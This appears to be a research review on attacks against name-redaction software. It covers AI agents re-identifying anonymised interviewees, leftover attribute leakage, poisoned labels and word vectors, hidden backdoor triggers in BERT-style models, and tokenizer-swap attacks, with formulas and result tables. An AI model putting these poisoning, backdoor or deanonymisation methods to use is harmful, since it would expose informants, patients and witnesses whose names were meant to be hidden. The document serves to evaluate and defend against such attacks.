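An attacker who wants to expose one particular person can rarely rely on the software missing that person's name by accident. The Yellow Card model, for example, missed an Indian name in one report but found the same name in another. Most of the accidental leaks in that test were also harmless, whereas an attacker would choose a name because exposing it does harm.

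This reply is weaker when the person has a name like Guy Strong, which a detector may miss anyway. It also fails when a thief will take any name, because Sánchez and colleagues collected thousands of leaked names with a simple search. Tampering therefore adds most when the attacker wants a specific person whose name the software normally finds.

For most archives, accidental misses are still the bigger problem. They already expose people in real files, researchers can measure them, and better training can reduce them. In the Yellow Card study, adding the scheme's own reports to the training data raised recall from 66% to 87%. Archives about informants or people fleeing violence have more reason to worry about tampering, because somebody may be looking for a particular person in them.

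### Identifying people after the names are gone

In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from around 650,000 users, with a code in place of each user's identity. Journalists identified one woman from her searches, including queries about her neighbourhood. An attacker who can identify people this way may not need to make a detector miss their names.

AI models that can search the web now do much of this detective work automatically. To measure how well they do it, Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, needed anonymous interviews with speakers whose identities they knew. They started with 822 people who had answered questions about themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum, and had linked to web pages about themselves. For each person, a language model gathered facts from those pages and wrote an invented interview in which the person talks about using AI at work.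 Wen and Li removed all personal names, along with details such as the name of a company the speaker had founded. When they asked 30 people to tell a sample of these interviews from real ones, the answers were right 49.3% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Wen and Li then instructed AI models to identify each speaker. Most could make up to ten web searches per interview, and the researchers blocked results from r/IAmA. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three models identified 15% to 28% of speakers without searching, using only what they had learned in training.

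Each guess came with a confidence rating. For the six strongest configurations with web search, high-confidence guesses were right 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them.

To test defences, Wen and Li chose 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had already identified the speaker. They altered the text in several ways and ran 12 configurations on each version.

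| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average share of speakers identified |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 0% | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks the remaining named items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Presidio masks them, then a model paraphrases the text | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| A model trained on earlier attacks picks phrases to redact | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| A model replaces identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

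After Presidio masked the 143 interviews, at least one configuration still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Presidio removed little because most of the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and a period of time. The 85.3% is not a general success rate, because Wen and Li picked interviews on which an attack had already worked and counted a success by any one of the 12 configurations.

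The people in the test were also unusually easy to find, since they had all published information about themselves. Wen and Li say their results do not estimate the risk to the whole population. When they tried the method on 1,250 real interviews released by the AI company Anthropic, they found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. Nobody outside Anthropic knows who the speakers were, so those matches are uncertain.

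The rate was far lower in a test on the Google search records. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, targeted 98,501 real people in six countries, such as participants in conferences or sports events. They built a profile of each person from public sources and looked for that person's searches, and Google checked the suspected matches. They identified 0.094% of their targets, or about 93 people. Each confirmed match took about three hours of work and cost €105, which they consider too little to deter an attacker.

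d'Entremont and colleagues judge this risk insignificant, since it falls below the 0.47% limit they had set beforehand. But they assumed that the name detector had a recall of at least 0.88 and did not test it. Sánchez and colleagues identified dozens of people in the same kind of data by starting from names that the detector had missed. The two tests had different targets and methods, so their results do not contradict each other.

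### What remains besides identity

A redacted text can also reveal facts about a person without revealing who it is. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, asked language models to guess people's sex, occupation or relationships from medical exam cases, court judgments and synthetic social media posts that software had already de-identified. Given a man and a woman from the medical cases, the model rated the man as more likely to be male 89% of the time. For the first person named in each court judgment, the figure was 98%. The text still contained words such as "he" and "wife".

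Knowing someone's sex does not identify them, but it narrows the search. Duong and colleagues were mainly interested in whether the usual privacy scores can be trusted. They used a score that measures how far a text moves the model from its first guess towards certainty about the true answer:

leakage = (probability after reading − probability before reading) ÷ (1 − probability before reading)

If the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.5 before reading the text and 0.9 afterwards, the leakage is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If the text misleads the model and the probability falls to 0.2, the result is negative and counts as zero, so a misleading text gets the same score as one that reveals nothing.

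Duong and colleagues exploited this by swapping the words that indicate sex, such as writing "he" for "she". On the medical cases, this version had the best privacy score of the eight they compared on the same items. When they told the model about the swap, the average probability it gave to the true answer rose from 0.252 to 0.769, because the information was still in the text for anyone who knew the rule.

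### Doubts about attacks on redacted text

Ochs and Habernal (2026), in *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques*, argue that researchers have overestimated how well attacks on redacted text work. In one experiment they criticise, GPT-3 identified 59% of the people in redacted biographies of celebrities. The model had learned about these celebrities in training, so the result is weak evidence about private people. In another, researchers fine-tuned language models on the original documents, then had them fill in the masked names. The models recovered up to 18% of names, but none when fine-tuned on redacted documents instead.

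Ochs and Habernal published this criticism in March 2026, before *AGENTDOXX* appeared, but part of it also applies to that test, because some of the models identified people from what they had learned in training and all the biographical facts were public. Wen and Li's results still matter because the interviews stand in for something private. Linking a film critic's public career to what the critic said about relying on AI in an anonymous interview does harm, even if every clue came from a public web page.

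Ochs and Habernal also ran two small attacks on text that their model had probably not seen. They used 41 transcripts of little-watched travel videos and 28 Czech court notices that courts had posted online only briefly. Presidio and spaCy masked the sensitive items, and a language model made three guesses at each. It recovered 19% of the items in the video transcripts and 5.5% in the court notices. For personal names, the rates were 15.5% and 0.8%. Most names it recovered from the videos belonged to public or religious figures, and it did not recover the video creators' names.

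The model recovered few names from the court notices, and in one case it relied on a name detector's miss. The notice contained the same sentence, with the same name, three times. Presidio masked the name twice and missed it once, and the model used the visible copy to fill in the other two. A single miss, whether accidental or planted, can therefore undo correct redactions elsewhere in the file.

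For people with detailed public profiles, a tampered detector may add little, because context often identifies them even when their names are removed. Many patients and witnesses have no such profile. Identifying them from context takes distinctive details, outside information and some luck, and the result may still be a guess. A name left in the text makes them much easier to identify without any of this, and an attacker can look for it in a million files with an ordinary search.

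### Thieves have easier routes

The closest known case to an attack on redaction software is a fake copy of Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found in May 2026. The copy delivered password-stealing malware, but HiddenLayer reported no tampering with a name detector. The attackers copied OpenAI's model card, including the link to the original. Their file first ran a dummy model with fake training output to look genuine, then secretly downloaded the malware.

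HiddenLayer thinks the attackers inflated the repository's roughly 244,000 downloads. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, which supports this view. The number of people who ran the file is unknown.

The program collected saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, file-transfer software settings and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. It also took screenshots. A tampered name detector would not have helped the attackers steal any of this.

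The attackers may not have cared about redaction. HiddenLayer found nearly identical hidden code in six other repositories, which were under a different account and used the names of language models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Privacy Filter was probably useful to the attackers because it was new and many people were looking for it.

Password theft of this kind is a large business. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* cites data from the security company KELA on at least 347 million stolen logins, which password-stealing programs originally took from about 3.9 million infected machines.

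A stolen login can be more useful than a tampered detector to someone who wants names, because it may open the original files. It can also take fewer steps. Suppose a tampering attack has five: the altered model has to get into use, pass the organisation's tests, process the right file, and leave a name that reviewers overlook, and then the attacker has to obtain the released copy. If each step succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5^5). Suppose stealing a login takes only two steps: infecting the right computer and using the password before anyone changes it. At the same odds, the theft succeeds 25% of the time (0.5^2). These numbers are invented and real steps are not independent, but each additional step is another point where the attack can fail.

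Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) make a similar judgement in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*. They write, in passing and without measurements, that large data breaches often offer a simpler path to sensitive information than attacks on models. Their paper is about models that reveal patient data they were trained on, not about redaction. They still want hospitals to take leaks from models seriously, partly because existing privacy laws give little guidance on them.

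The argument is especially strong when the attacker is an insider. A contractor who labels names in police reports has already read the reports and can leak them without tampering with anything. The contractor would need a tampered model only to reach files that arrive later, or to divert suspicion from people who had access.

However, a stolen password does not suit every attacker. Some archives require a second proof of identity or have no connection to the internet, and the redacted copies may be the only text that leaves them. A break-in can also leave traces in the access logs, and if the police discover that someone has opened an informant's file, they can warn the informant or move them to safety. If a tampered detector leaves the name in a released report, the police may not know that the informant is in danger.

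Recorded crimes are also better evidence about some attackers than others. People who steal passwords usually want money and can sell what they take to many buyers. Someone hunting for one witness may accept a slower, less certain method, but would probably still try a bribe or a stolen login first.

### The record of real cases

A search of research papers posted online since the start of 2025 found no recorded case of a poisoned redaction model. The search did not cover news reports, court records or companies' own incident reports, which could contain one. The TrojAI programme checked public model repositories and also found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, though its check was not specific to redaction.

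The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes. A bank notices missing money, but an organisation that finds a leaked name has little reason to suspect tampering, and may black it out without investigating. The lack of cases does suggest that nobody has carried out an attack large or clumsy enough to attract attention, but it is much weaker evidence against an attack on a single name in a single archive.

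## Whether poisoned training data can hide a chosen name

An attacker who labels Ben Morgan's name as background (O) in the training data hopes that the finished model will miss it wherever it appears. The way these models learn suggests that this could work, and would work better for some names than for others.

### How wrong labels change a prediction

For each token in the training text, the model produces a probability for every possible tag. Training compares these probabilities with the labels in the data. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026), in *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, take as their starting point. For N tokens it is

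loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

where p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token's label in the training data, p₂ is the same for the second token, and so on. A token whose recorded label gets a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total before the division, and one whose label gets 0.01 adds 4.61. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring the average down. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a label is true.

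Suppose a rare name occurs 15 times in the training data, 3 times with the correct person label and 12 times with O. Suppose also that the model has only the name to go on, so it must give the same probability p of "person" every time. The average loss for this name is

−(3 × ln p + 12 × ln(1 − p)) ÷ 15

The result is 1.86 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.50 when p is 0.2. It then rises again, to 0.64 when p is 0.05. The result is lowest when p is exactly 0.2, the share of labels that are correct (3 out of 15).

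This is because, in a single training step, a correct label raises the name's "person" score in proportion to 1 − p, and a wrong label lowers it in proportion to p. These changes cancel when 3 × (1 − p) = 12 × p, which again gives p = 0.2. At a 20% chance of "person", the model labels the name O, so it stays in the text.

If a common name has 3,000 correct labels and the same 12 wrong ones, the model's probability that it is a name will be about 3,000 ÷ 3,012, or 99.6%, and the software will still mask it. The attacker would need 3,000 wrong labels to lower that probability to 50%. The size of the whole dataset doesn't affect this calculation, so a million extra sentences won't protect a rare name if none of them mentions it.

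Some very simple systems do work this way. Agarwal, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested one in *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions*. It gives each word its most frequent tag from the training data. On English news, its precision was 0.841 but its recall was only 0.566, partly because it gives every unfamiliar word the tag O. Modern detectors do much better because they also use the rest of the sentence.

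### How context can rescue the name

In the sentence "My name is ___", almost anything in the gap is a person's name. Suppose this wording is 20 times as common around names as around background words. The rare name alone has a 20% probability of being labelled "person", which gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If the two clues are independent, the wording raises the odds to 0.25 × 20 = 5, a probability of 83%, and the software masks the name. If the wording were only twice as common around names, the odds would be 0.5, a probability of 33%, and the software would leave the name visible.

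The software might therefore mask the name in some sentences of a report and leave it in others, and a single visible mention can be enough for an attacker.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how much each clue contributes by training versions of BERT that received only the word itself or only its surroundings. The table gives their F1 scores for all names, including those of places and organisations. The model for the first two rows was trained on news, so the Wikipedia text differed from its training data.

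| Test text | Word and context | Word only | Context only |
|---|---|---|---|
| News (CoNLL 2003) | 0.925 | 0.803 | 0.516 |
| Wikipedia | 0.752 | 0.580 | 0.522 |
| News (MUC-6) | 0.967 | 0.765 | 0.735 |

Context was a much weaker clue than the word itself in the first collection but almost as good in the other two, so the protection it gives depends heavily on the kind of document. When Agarwal and colleagues showed annotators sentences that a context-only model had got wrong, with the name hidden, the annotators usually could not work out the type of name either.

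An attacker could also plant the name in sentences with strong clues that it is a person's name, such as "My name is". The model can then reduce its loss on those sentences by learning that the words after "My name is" are a person unless they are "Ben Morgan". This exception doesn't raise the loss on sentences with other names.

This exception is harder to learn because other people in the training data are called Ben or Morgan, and their names carry correct labels. Pre-training also makes it harder to learn, because it gives words with similar uses similar vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a detector can therefore treat a name as familiar even if none of its labelled examples contain it. By this reasoning, an unusual surname should be easier to hide than "Ben Morgan", though their experiments did not involve poisoning.

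### Random mistakes and repeated ones

Twelve wrong labels might have no effect, because pre-trained models can learn from training data without picking up its mistakes. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT on news text after randomly changing up to half of the labels. BERT first learned the general patterns. Its scores then barely moved for several more passes through the data, and it kept predicting the true labels for the mislabelled words. It started to memorise the mistakes only after that. With 30% of the labels wrong, stopping training before this memorisation began, while its scores were steady, reduced its performance by only 0.9%.

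Tänzer and colleagues also removed most of the sentences that contained place names. BERT needed at least 25 such sentences before it began to recognise places, and its score levelled off at around 100. In a biomedical collection it needed almost 50. This suggests a dozen poisoned sentences could be too few. But BERT had to learn a category with many different members, and learning an exception for one repeated name may take fewer examples.

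An attacker's wrong labels are also consistent with each other, unlike random ones. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) compared random mistakes with real ones from experts, crowd workers and automatic labelling. They fine-tuned the same model on 5,885 news sentences with each set of labels. Correct labels gave an F1 of 0.940. Random mistakes at a rate of 5.9% reduced it only to 0.937, while the experts' real mistakes, at 5.5%, reduced it to 0.898.

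The model began to fit the real mistakes immediately, without the phase in which BERT had ignored random ones. It did badly on test names that people or software had mislabelled in the training data, whereas with low rates of random mistakes it recognised the mislabelled names about as well as the others. Real mistakes probably had this effect because they follow patterns that a model can learn.

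This is the best support for the label argument in NER, since it connects wrong labels in training to later errors on the same names. It doesn't demonstrate an attack, because nobody chose which names to mislabel, and the names included places and organisations. About three quarters of the experts' mistakes were wrong categories, which may not leak anything. But in the two sets from crowd workers, around 60% of the mistakes were missing labels, which are what someone attacking redaction software would want.

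The length of training could matter too. Organisations that fine-tune a detector on a small dataset may go through it many times, which gives the model more opportunity to memorise the examples. In OpenAI's test with SPY, a modest amount of labelled text changed which names Privacy Filter masked. De Bourcy and colleagues got their best results after 13 passes through 1% of the examples and 39 passes through 10%, but they did not test wrong labels.

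### Hiding company names with altered tweets

In *Humpty Dumpty*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made chosen names harder for NER models to detect, without changing any labels. They tampered with the text used to train the models' word vectors. Developers at that time often trained word vectors on a huge collection of unlabelled text, then used them in an NER model trained on a much smaller labelled collection.

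The vectors came from a method called GloVe, which counts how often words appear near each other. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so company names are grouped in one region and place names in another. An NER model can recognise a new company name by the position of its vector. Researchers usually measure how close two vectors are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

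In a toy example with two numbers per word, companies point towards (1, 0) and places towards (0, 1). A company name at (0.9, 0.3) has a similarity of 0.95 to companies and 0.32 to places. If new text uses the name like a place name, its vector might move to (0.4, 0.9). The similarities would then be 0.41 and 0.91, and the NER model would probably label it a place.

Schuster and colleagues trained GloVe word vectors on about 45 million English tweets from October 2018. They targeted about 65 one-word company names that did not appear as companies in the labelled training data. They added short sequences of words to the tweets to move each name's vector towards those of five common place names and away from those of its five nearest companies. Then they retrained the vectors and two NER systems. Before the attack, the system that used only these vectors had an F1 of 0.32. The other also used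 the letters in each word and a second kind of vector that changes with context, and its F1 was 0.42.

The table shows how many of the target names each system tagged as companies and as places. The attacks differed in how much text they could add for a name, relative to how often the name already appeared.

| Limit on added text | Fuller system: company | Fuller system: place | Vectors only: company | Vectors only: place |
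|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1/40 of existing uses, at most 2,500 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1/4 of existing uses, at most 2,500 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| 1/2 of existing uses, at most 5,000 | 6 | 19 | 1 | 22 |

The largest attack cut the number of companies recognised from 12 to 6 in the fuller system and from 5 to 1 in the other. Overall F1 changed by less than 0.01 in the fuller system and less than 0.03 in the other. Schuster and colleagues attribute these small changes to chance differences between training runs, so an operator who looked only at the overall score would not have noticed the attack.

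They could also make names easier to recognise. They moved an invented word's vector towards those of known companies, then gave that vector to other company names. The fuller system then recognised 25 of those names instead of 7.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about redaction. It hid the names of companies, not people, and the systems recognised few of the targets even before the attack. After it, they tagged many of the names as locations, which a redaction system may mask anyway. The number of names tagged as either companies or locations rose from 16 to 25 in the fuller system and from 9 to 23 in the other, so a redaction tool that masked both categories would have masked more of these names after the attack. An attacker who wanted a name to stay visible would have to move it towards ordinary background words, which Schuster and colleagues did not try.

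GloVe gives each word one fixed vector, whereas newer models compute a word's vector from the sentence around it. Changing a name's fixed vector therefore no longer determines how the model represents the name. The fuller system, which had some ability to use context in this way, still recognised 6 of its 12 companies after the attack, compared with 1 of 5 for the simpler system. To attack current models in the same way, an attacker would have to poison the pre-training text, and the effect would have to persist through fine-tuning.

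### A test on Italian court judgments

Marulli, Verde and Campanile (2021), in *Exploring Data and Model Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning-Based NLP Systems*, studied poisoned word vectors in a task closer to redaction. Their NER model searched Italian civil judgments for sensitive details, including names, so that court staff could protect the people involved. They altered about 5,000 of their 19,927 Ministry of Justice documents before training the vectors.

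They did not target a chosen name. To create a trigger, they placed rare Italian words next to legal roles such as "applicant" or "witness" and labelled the sensitive details nearby as harmless. The altered documents made up 2,500 of the 12,000 in the NER model's labelled training set, a far larger share than an outside attacker could expect to control.

On unaltered documents, the poisoned model performed almost as well as the clean one, with a recall of 0.890 against 0.900. On a test set in which 500 of the 2,500 documents contained triggers, the poisoned model had the higher recall, 0.865 against 0.785. If the attack had made the model miss names, one would expect its recall to be lower than the clean model's.

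One possible explanation is that the test counted the attacker's false labels as correct, in which case a high score would mean that the attack had worked. Marulli and colleagues do not make clear whether it did. Counting false labels as correct would also not easily explain why the clean model's recall fell so far. The model missed about 14,000 more items out of 125,000, but the test documents contained an average of only four trigger phrases each. Marulli and colleagues call the work preliminary and conclude that the attack succeeded. Their figures show that poisoning can leave ordinary performance almost unchanged, but do not show that it exposed anyone's name.

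### Evidence from current models

Other kinds of model can learn to treat one name differently. In an early example, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues added 50 examples to the training data of a model that classifies text as positive or negative. The model then frequently labelled text containing "James Bond" as positive, although none of the 50 examples mentioned him. *ToxScreen* (2026) applies the idea to a current language model, using poisoned data meant to make it describe Elon Musk negatively and behave normally otherwise. The only trigger is a reference to Musk, including "Musk", "Elon" and descriptions such as "the Tesla CEO". An attack on a redaction model would have fewer kinds of reference to cover, because one visible surname may be enough to identify someone.

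*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, June 2026) reported that poisoned training data could make a safety detector wrongly flag harmless queries that named one particular entity. Someone attacking redaction software would want the opposite error, a missed name.

The number of poisoned examples needed may not grow with the dataset. In one set of experiments on fine-tuning language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, made more difference. The number of examples needed ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

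These attacks planted separate triggers in models that generate text, so the figures do not apply to name detectors. But the results are consistent with the label example. A made-up trigger is like a name that appears nowhere in the clean data, so more clean text adds no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. For a common personal name, however, a larger dataset would usually contain more correct examples.

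### When another AI model writes the labels

An attacker's wrong labels only affect a model if the developer trains on them. Many developers now have a large language model label the text instead, then train a smaller NER model on the result. OpenAI did this for part of Privacy Filter's training data. According to de Bourcy and colleagues, a model from the GPT-5 family labeled the public text that came without labels, using two prompt formats and two levels of reasoning.

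Using a model to label the training data makes the simple attack harder. If someone posts a dozen sentences about Ben Morgan online and a developer collects them, the labelling model will probably mark his name correctly, and the attacker will have added 12 correct labels. To get wrong ones, the attacker would have to mislead the labelling model, tamper with it or change its output afterwards.

But if the labelling model makes a mistake, the smaller model can learn it. In 2026, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that models trained on AI-written labels scored within about three points of the labelling model. On OntoNotes, a collection with 18 categories of name, a model trained on AI-written labels had an F1 of 0.655, compared with 0.820 for one trained on correct labels. Missed names made up 13.5% to 63% of the labelling errors, depending on the dataset and the prompt.

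A loss that ignores suspicious O labels recovered only about one point on the two datasets where it worked best. All these errors were accidental and spread across many names, so the experiments do not show whether a labelling model would miss one chosen person consistently enough that the smaller model would learn to miss them too. If it did, every detector trained on its labels could also miss that person.

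### What would settle it for personal names

A convincing experiment would fine-tune two copies of a current name detector on the same sentences about a chosen person, one with correct labels and the other with the name labeled O, the tag for words that aren't part of any entity. It would then test both copies on new documents and report how often the name gets a tag that the system does not mask, and how many documents leave the name visible at least once.

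The choice of names would matter as much as the method. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that average success rates can mislead. They ran 900 attacks on image classifiers, using pictures of planes, with eight attempts at each attack. On average, 79% of the attempts succeeded. Every attempt worked in 59% of the attacks, but in 17% of them fewer than four in ten did. Images that a model trained on unpoisoned data classified with high confidence were harder to attack. For some target categories, the success rate was as low as 47% for these images, compared with 94% for images classified with low confidence.

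If names behave the same way, the easiest to hide will be those the detector already tends to miss. The experiment should therefore report results separately for names the detector normally finds. It should include rare and common names, and names from different languages. It should also check people who share a first name or surname with the target, since an attack that exposed everyone named Morgan would be easier to notice.

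Researchers would have to vary both the number of correct labels and the number of wrong ones. If a few dozen wrong labels made the detector miss a name it normally catches in ordinary sentences, while recall for other names stayed the same, the threat to individuals would be real. If the attack worked only on names the detector already often missed, or only in sentences with no helpful context, ordinary misses would remain the larger problem for most people. The result would be more useful if the researchers then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean documents from a hospital or court, as a customer might, and tested the same names again.

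## Whether a hidden trigger can switch off name detection

Without a hidden trigger, poisoned labels have to outweigh the correct ones, which makes a common name like Ben Morgan hard to hide. A trigger could get around this. Suppose the training data labels a name correctly 3,000 times and as background 12 times, and all 12 wrong labels are in documents headed "Ref. 7Q", a heading that appears nowhere else. The model can fit all 3,012 labels by learning to treat the name as a person's name except under that heading. It will then still find the name when tested on ordinary documents.

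### Training for two results

The attacker has two goals: correct tags on clean text, and background labels (O) on text that contains the trigger. Someone who controls the training can combine them into one quantity for the training to reduce:

total loss = loss on clean text + λ × loss on triggered text

The number λ sets the weight of the second goal. The loss on triggered text is low when the model tags the names in it as O. An attacker who can only add training examples does not control λ, but can still supply triggered documents in which names are labeled O. The developer's ordinary training then reduces both losses.

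A model with only two labels shows what the trigger does. It converts its scores for a word into a probability:

probability of "name" = e^n ÷ (e^n + e^b)

where n is the score for "name", b is the score for "background" and e is about 2.718. If a name scores 4 for "name" and 1 for "background", the probability is 95%. A trigger that adds 6 to the background score raises it to 7 and cuts the probability to 5%, so the software leaves the name visible.

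A weaker trigger that adds 2 leaves the probability at 73%, so the software still masks the name. A more obvious name, with scores of 9 and 1, keeps a probability of 88% even when the trigger adds 6. The same trigger can therefore expose some names in a document but not others.

In a detector that scores whole sequences, a trigger that affects only "Morgan" might expose the surname and leave "Ben" masked.

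*BadNL* (2020), an early paper on backdoors in language models, measures how often triggered text gets the label the attacker wants and how well the model still performs on clean text. For redaction, these become the attack success rate and recall on clean text. Suppose a tampered model finds 190 of 200 names in ordinary documents, a recall of 0.95. With the trigger added, it labels 171 of those 190 names O, so the attack success rate is 90%.

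A fair test would also run an untampered model on documents containing the trigger, because odd words can cause errors by themselves. Yang and colleagues found that NER models rely heavily on the words at the edges of a name. They suspected that inserting such words elsewhere in a sentence could cause an ordinary model to make labeling errors. If an untampered model missed 8 of the 190 names after testers added "Ref. 7Q", those 8 misses would not be evidence of a backdoor.

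### One name or every name

Some triggers would affect only one name. For example, "Ref. 7Q" might make the model miss Ben Morgan but still mask everyone else in the file. The name itself can also be the trigger, which has the same effect as successfully poisoning that name's labels. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (2023) used this idea to protect people by planting backdoors in CLIP, a model that links text with images, so that it no longer recognised chosen names and faces.

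Other triggers would expose every name in the document, which suits an attacker who doesn't have particular people in mind. But a reviewer is more likely to notice a page with no redactions than a page with one name left in.

For a trigger to affect a whole document, the model also has to read it together with each name. Models such as BERT calculate each word's scores partly from the other words they read with it, so a heading can change the tag of a name several lines below. But BERT reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so software has to split longer documents into pieces. A heading on page 1 would then have no effect on names on page 10 unless it appeared there too.

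### A backdoor in a shared pre-trained model

The clearest evidence that a trigger can make an NER model miss names comes from an older experiment. In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) tampered with BERT before it was fine-tuned. In their scenario, the attacker uploads the altered model to a public site without knowing what task it will be used for, and a user downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data.

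The model has no labels yet, so the attacker can't train it to give the label O. Shen and colleagues instead changed its internal output, a list of numbers for each word. They trained the altered model to give nearly the same numbers as an untouched copy for clean text, and a fixed list chosen in advance for text with a trigger.

When the user fine-tunes the model, a new final layer learns to turn these numbers into tags. If every word in a triggered sentence has the same numbers, every word gets the same tag. The attacker can't predict which tag that will be. The background tag may be the most likely, since most words in the training text have it, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

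They fine-tuned the altered BERT on CoNLL 2003, a collection of news text with labelled names of people, places, organisations and other things. On clean test text, it tagged 98.47% of the named items correctly. One trigger, a meaningless pair of letters, reduced this to 0%, and another reduced it to 0.05%. Accuracy across all words fell less, from 99.71% to 73.13%, presumably because most words are not part of a name and O is the correct tag for them.

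The model labelled most of the named items as background. The results do not list people separately, but an accuracy of 0% means that the model tagged no person's name correctly, though it may have put some in another category. The researchers tested the model after the user's fine-tuning, so the fault remained after that step.

More fine-tuning could remove the hidden trigger. In tests where a model classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, most triggers stayed effective until the fine-tuning set reached about 128,000 reviews. At 512,000 reviews, the attack no longer worked. Training on the same reviews up to 25 times weakened most triggers at first, but the effect then levelled off.

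Organisations that train name detectors often have far less data. The Yellow Card model was trained on fewer than 1,000 records and AnonCAT on 560 documents. A medical document may contain many sentences, so these counts are not directly comparable with counts of short reviews. But if NER behaves like the review task, ordinary fine-tuning on a few hundred documents would probably not remove such a backdoor.

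Longer texts sometimes needed more copies of the trigger. One copy was enough to change the model's answer for film reviews averaging 23 words, while one set of emails averaging 884 words needed about six. But film reviews of about 299 words needed only 1.5 copies on average, so length was not the only reason. These tasks give one label to a whole text, so an NER model might need a different number.

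In *BadPre*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested another altered version of BERT on the same news collection. BERT learns partly by guessing missing words, and they gave it random words as the correct answers whenever a trigger was present. They wanted the trigger to cause any wrong output rather than a particular tag.

After fine-tuning on clean data, the altered model scored 90.62 out of 100 on ordinary text, compared with 91.33 for an untampered model. Its score fell to 40.94 when the text contained triggers. The untampered model scored 87.95 on the same triggered text, so the odd words alone account for only a small part of the drop. Chen and colleagues do not report whether the altered model labelled the names as background or as another category.

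Planted behaviour does not always survive fine-tuning. In one study, the backdoor had almost no effect on the eight text-classification tasks tested when the false answers were words of opposite meaning instead of random words. The researchers suggest that the model learned little from these false answers because a word and its opposite fit the same sentences.

A later attack shows why a high success rate in NER may not mean that names leak. *UOR* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a backdoor designed for many tasks at once. For tasks that label each word, it targets the model's internal output for the trigger word itself. The attack could count as a success because the trigger word gets the wrong tag, even if the model still finds every name around it.

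### A changed dictionary

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues changed a language model's tokenizer but not its weights in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023). A tokenizer splits text into tokens and uses a dictionary to give each token a number. The model receives only these numbers.

Suppose "Morgan" is number 812 and "table" is number 377. If someone swaps the two entries, the model receives 377 whenever a document mentions Morgan. It processes the name as "table" and tags it O, so the redaction software leaves "Morgan" in the text, even though the model itself has not changed. The trigger is the name, so the attacker does not need to add anything to the document.

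A swap also makes everyone else named Morgan harder to detect, and the software may start masking the word "table". Many unusual names have no entry of their own, so the tokenizer splits them into shorter pieces. Changing one of those pieces could affect other words that contain it.

Huang and colleagues tried this on three NER models, again with the CoNLL 2003 news text. In one version they swapped dictionary entries, and in another they made the tokenizer insert one or more extra words next to the name. The table shows how often each attack worked and how much F1 fell on the wider test set. The insertion results are for words placed before the name.

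| Model | Swapped entries | One word inserted | Three words inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100%, F1 down 0.002 | 86%, F1 down 0.005 | 90%, F1 down 0.027 |
| GPT-2 | 100%, F1 down 0.001 | 87%, F1 down 0.003 | 90%, F1 down 0.035 |
| ALBERT | 100%, F1 down 0.002 | 88%, F1 down 0.008 | 92%, F1 down 0.034 |

An operator would probably not notice the drop in F1 from a swap, but might notice the drop from three inserted words. The swaps hid "USDA", "Reuters" and "World Cup", and the insertions affected "Reuters", "Internet" and "Japan", so neither attack targeted a person's name.

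The results also do not show how many of these items became background rather than moving to another category. In one illustration, the untampered model lists both "Joe Biden" and "U.S." as named items, while the tampered model lists only "U.S." Someone attacking redaction software would want this error, but it is only one example.

The experiment did not include later fine-tuning by the user. Fine-tuning might repair the fault if the training data contained the name with correct labels, because the model could learn that number 377 now stands for a person. It would be less likely to help with a name that did not appear in the data. Replacing the tokenizer with a clean copy would remove the fault.

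### Who could put a trigger in the text

Unless the trigger is the name itself, the attacker has to write it into the document or choose a phrase already there as the trigger. Many redacted files contain text from outsiders. A court may quote a litigant's statement, a hospital may store a patient's messages, and a letter to a government agency may later be released under a freedom of information request.

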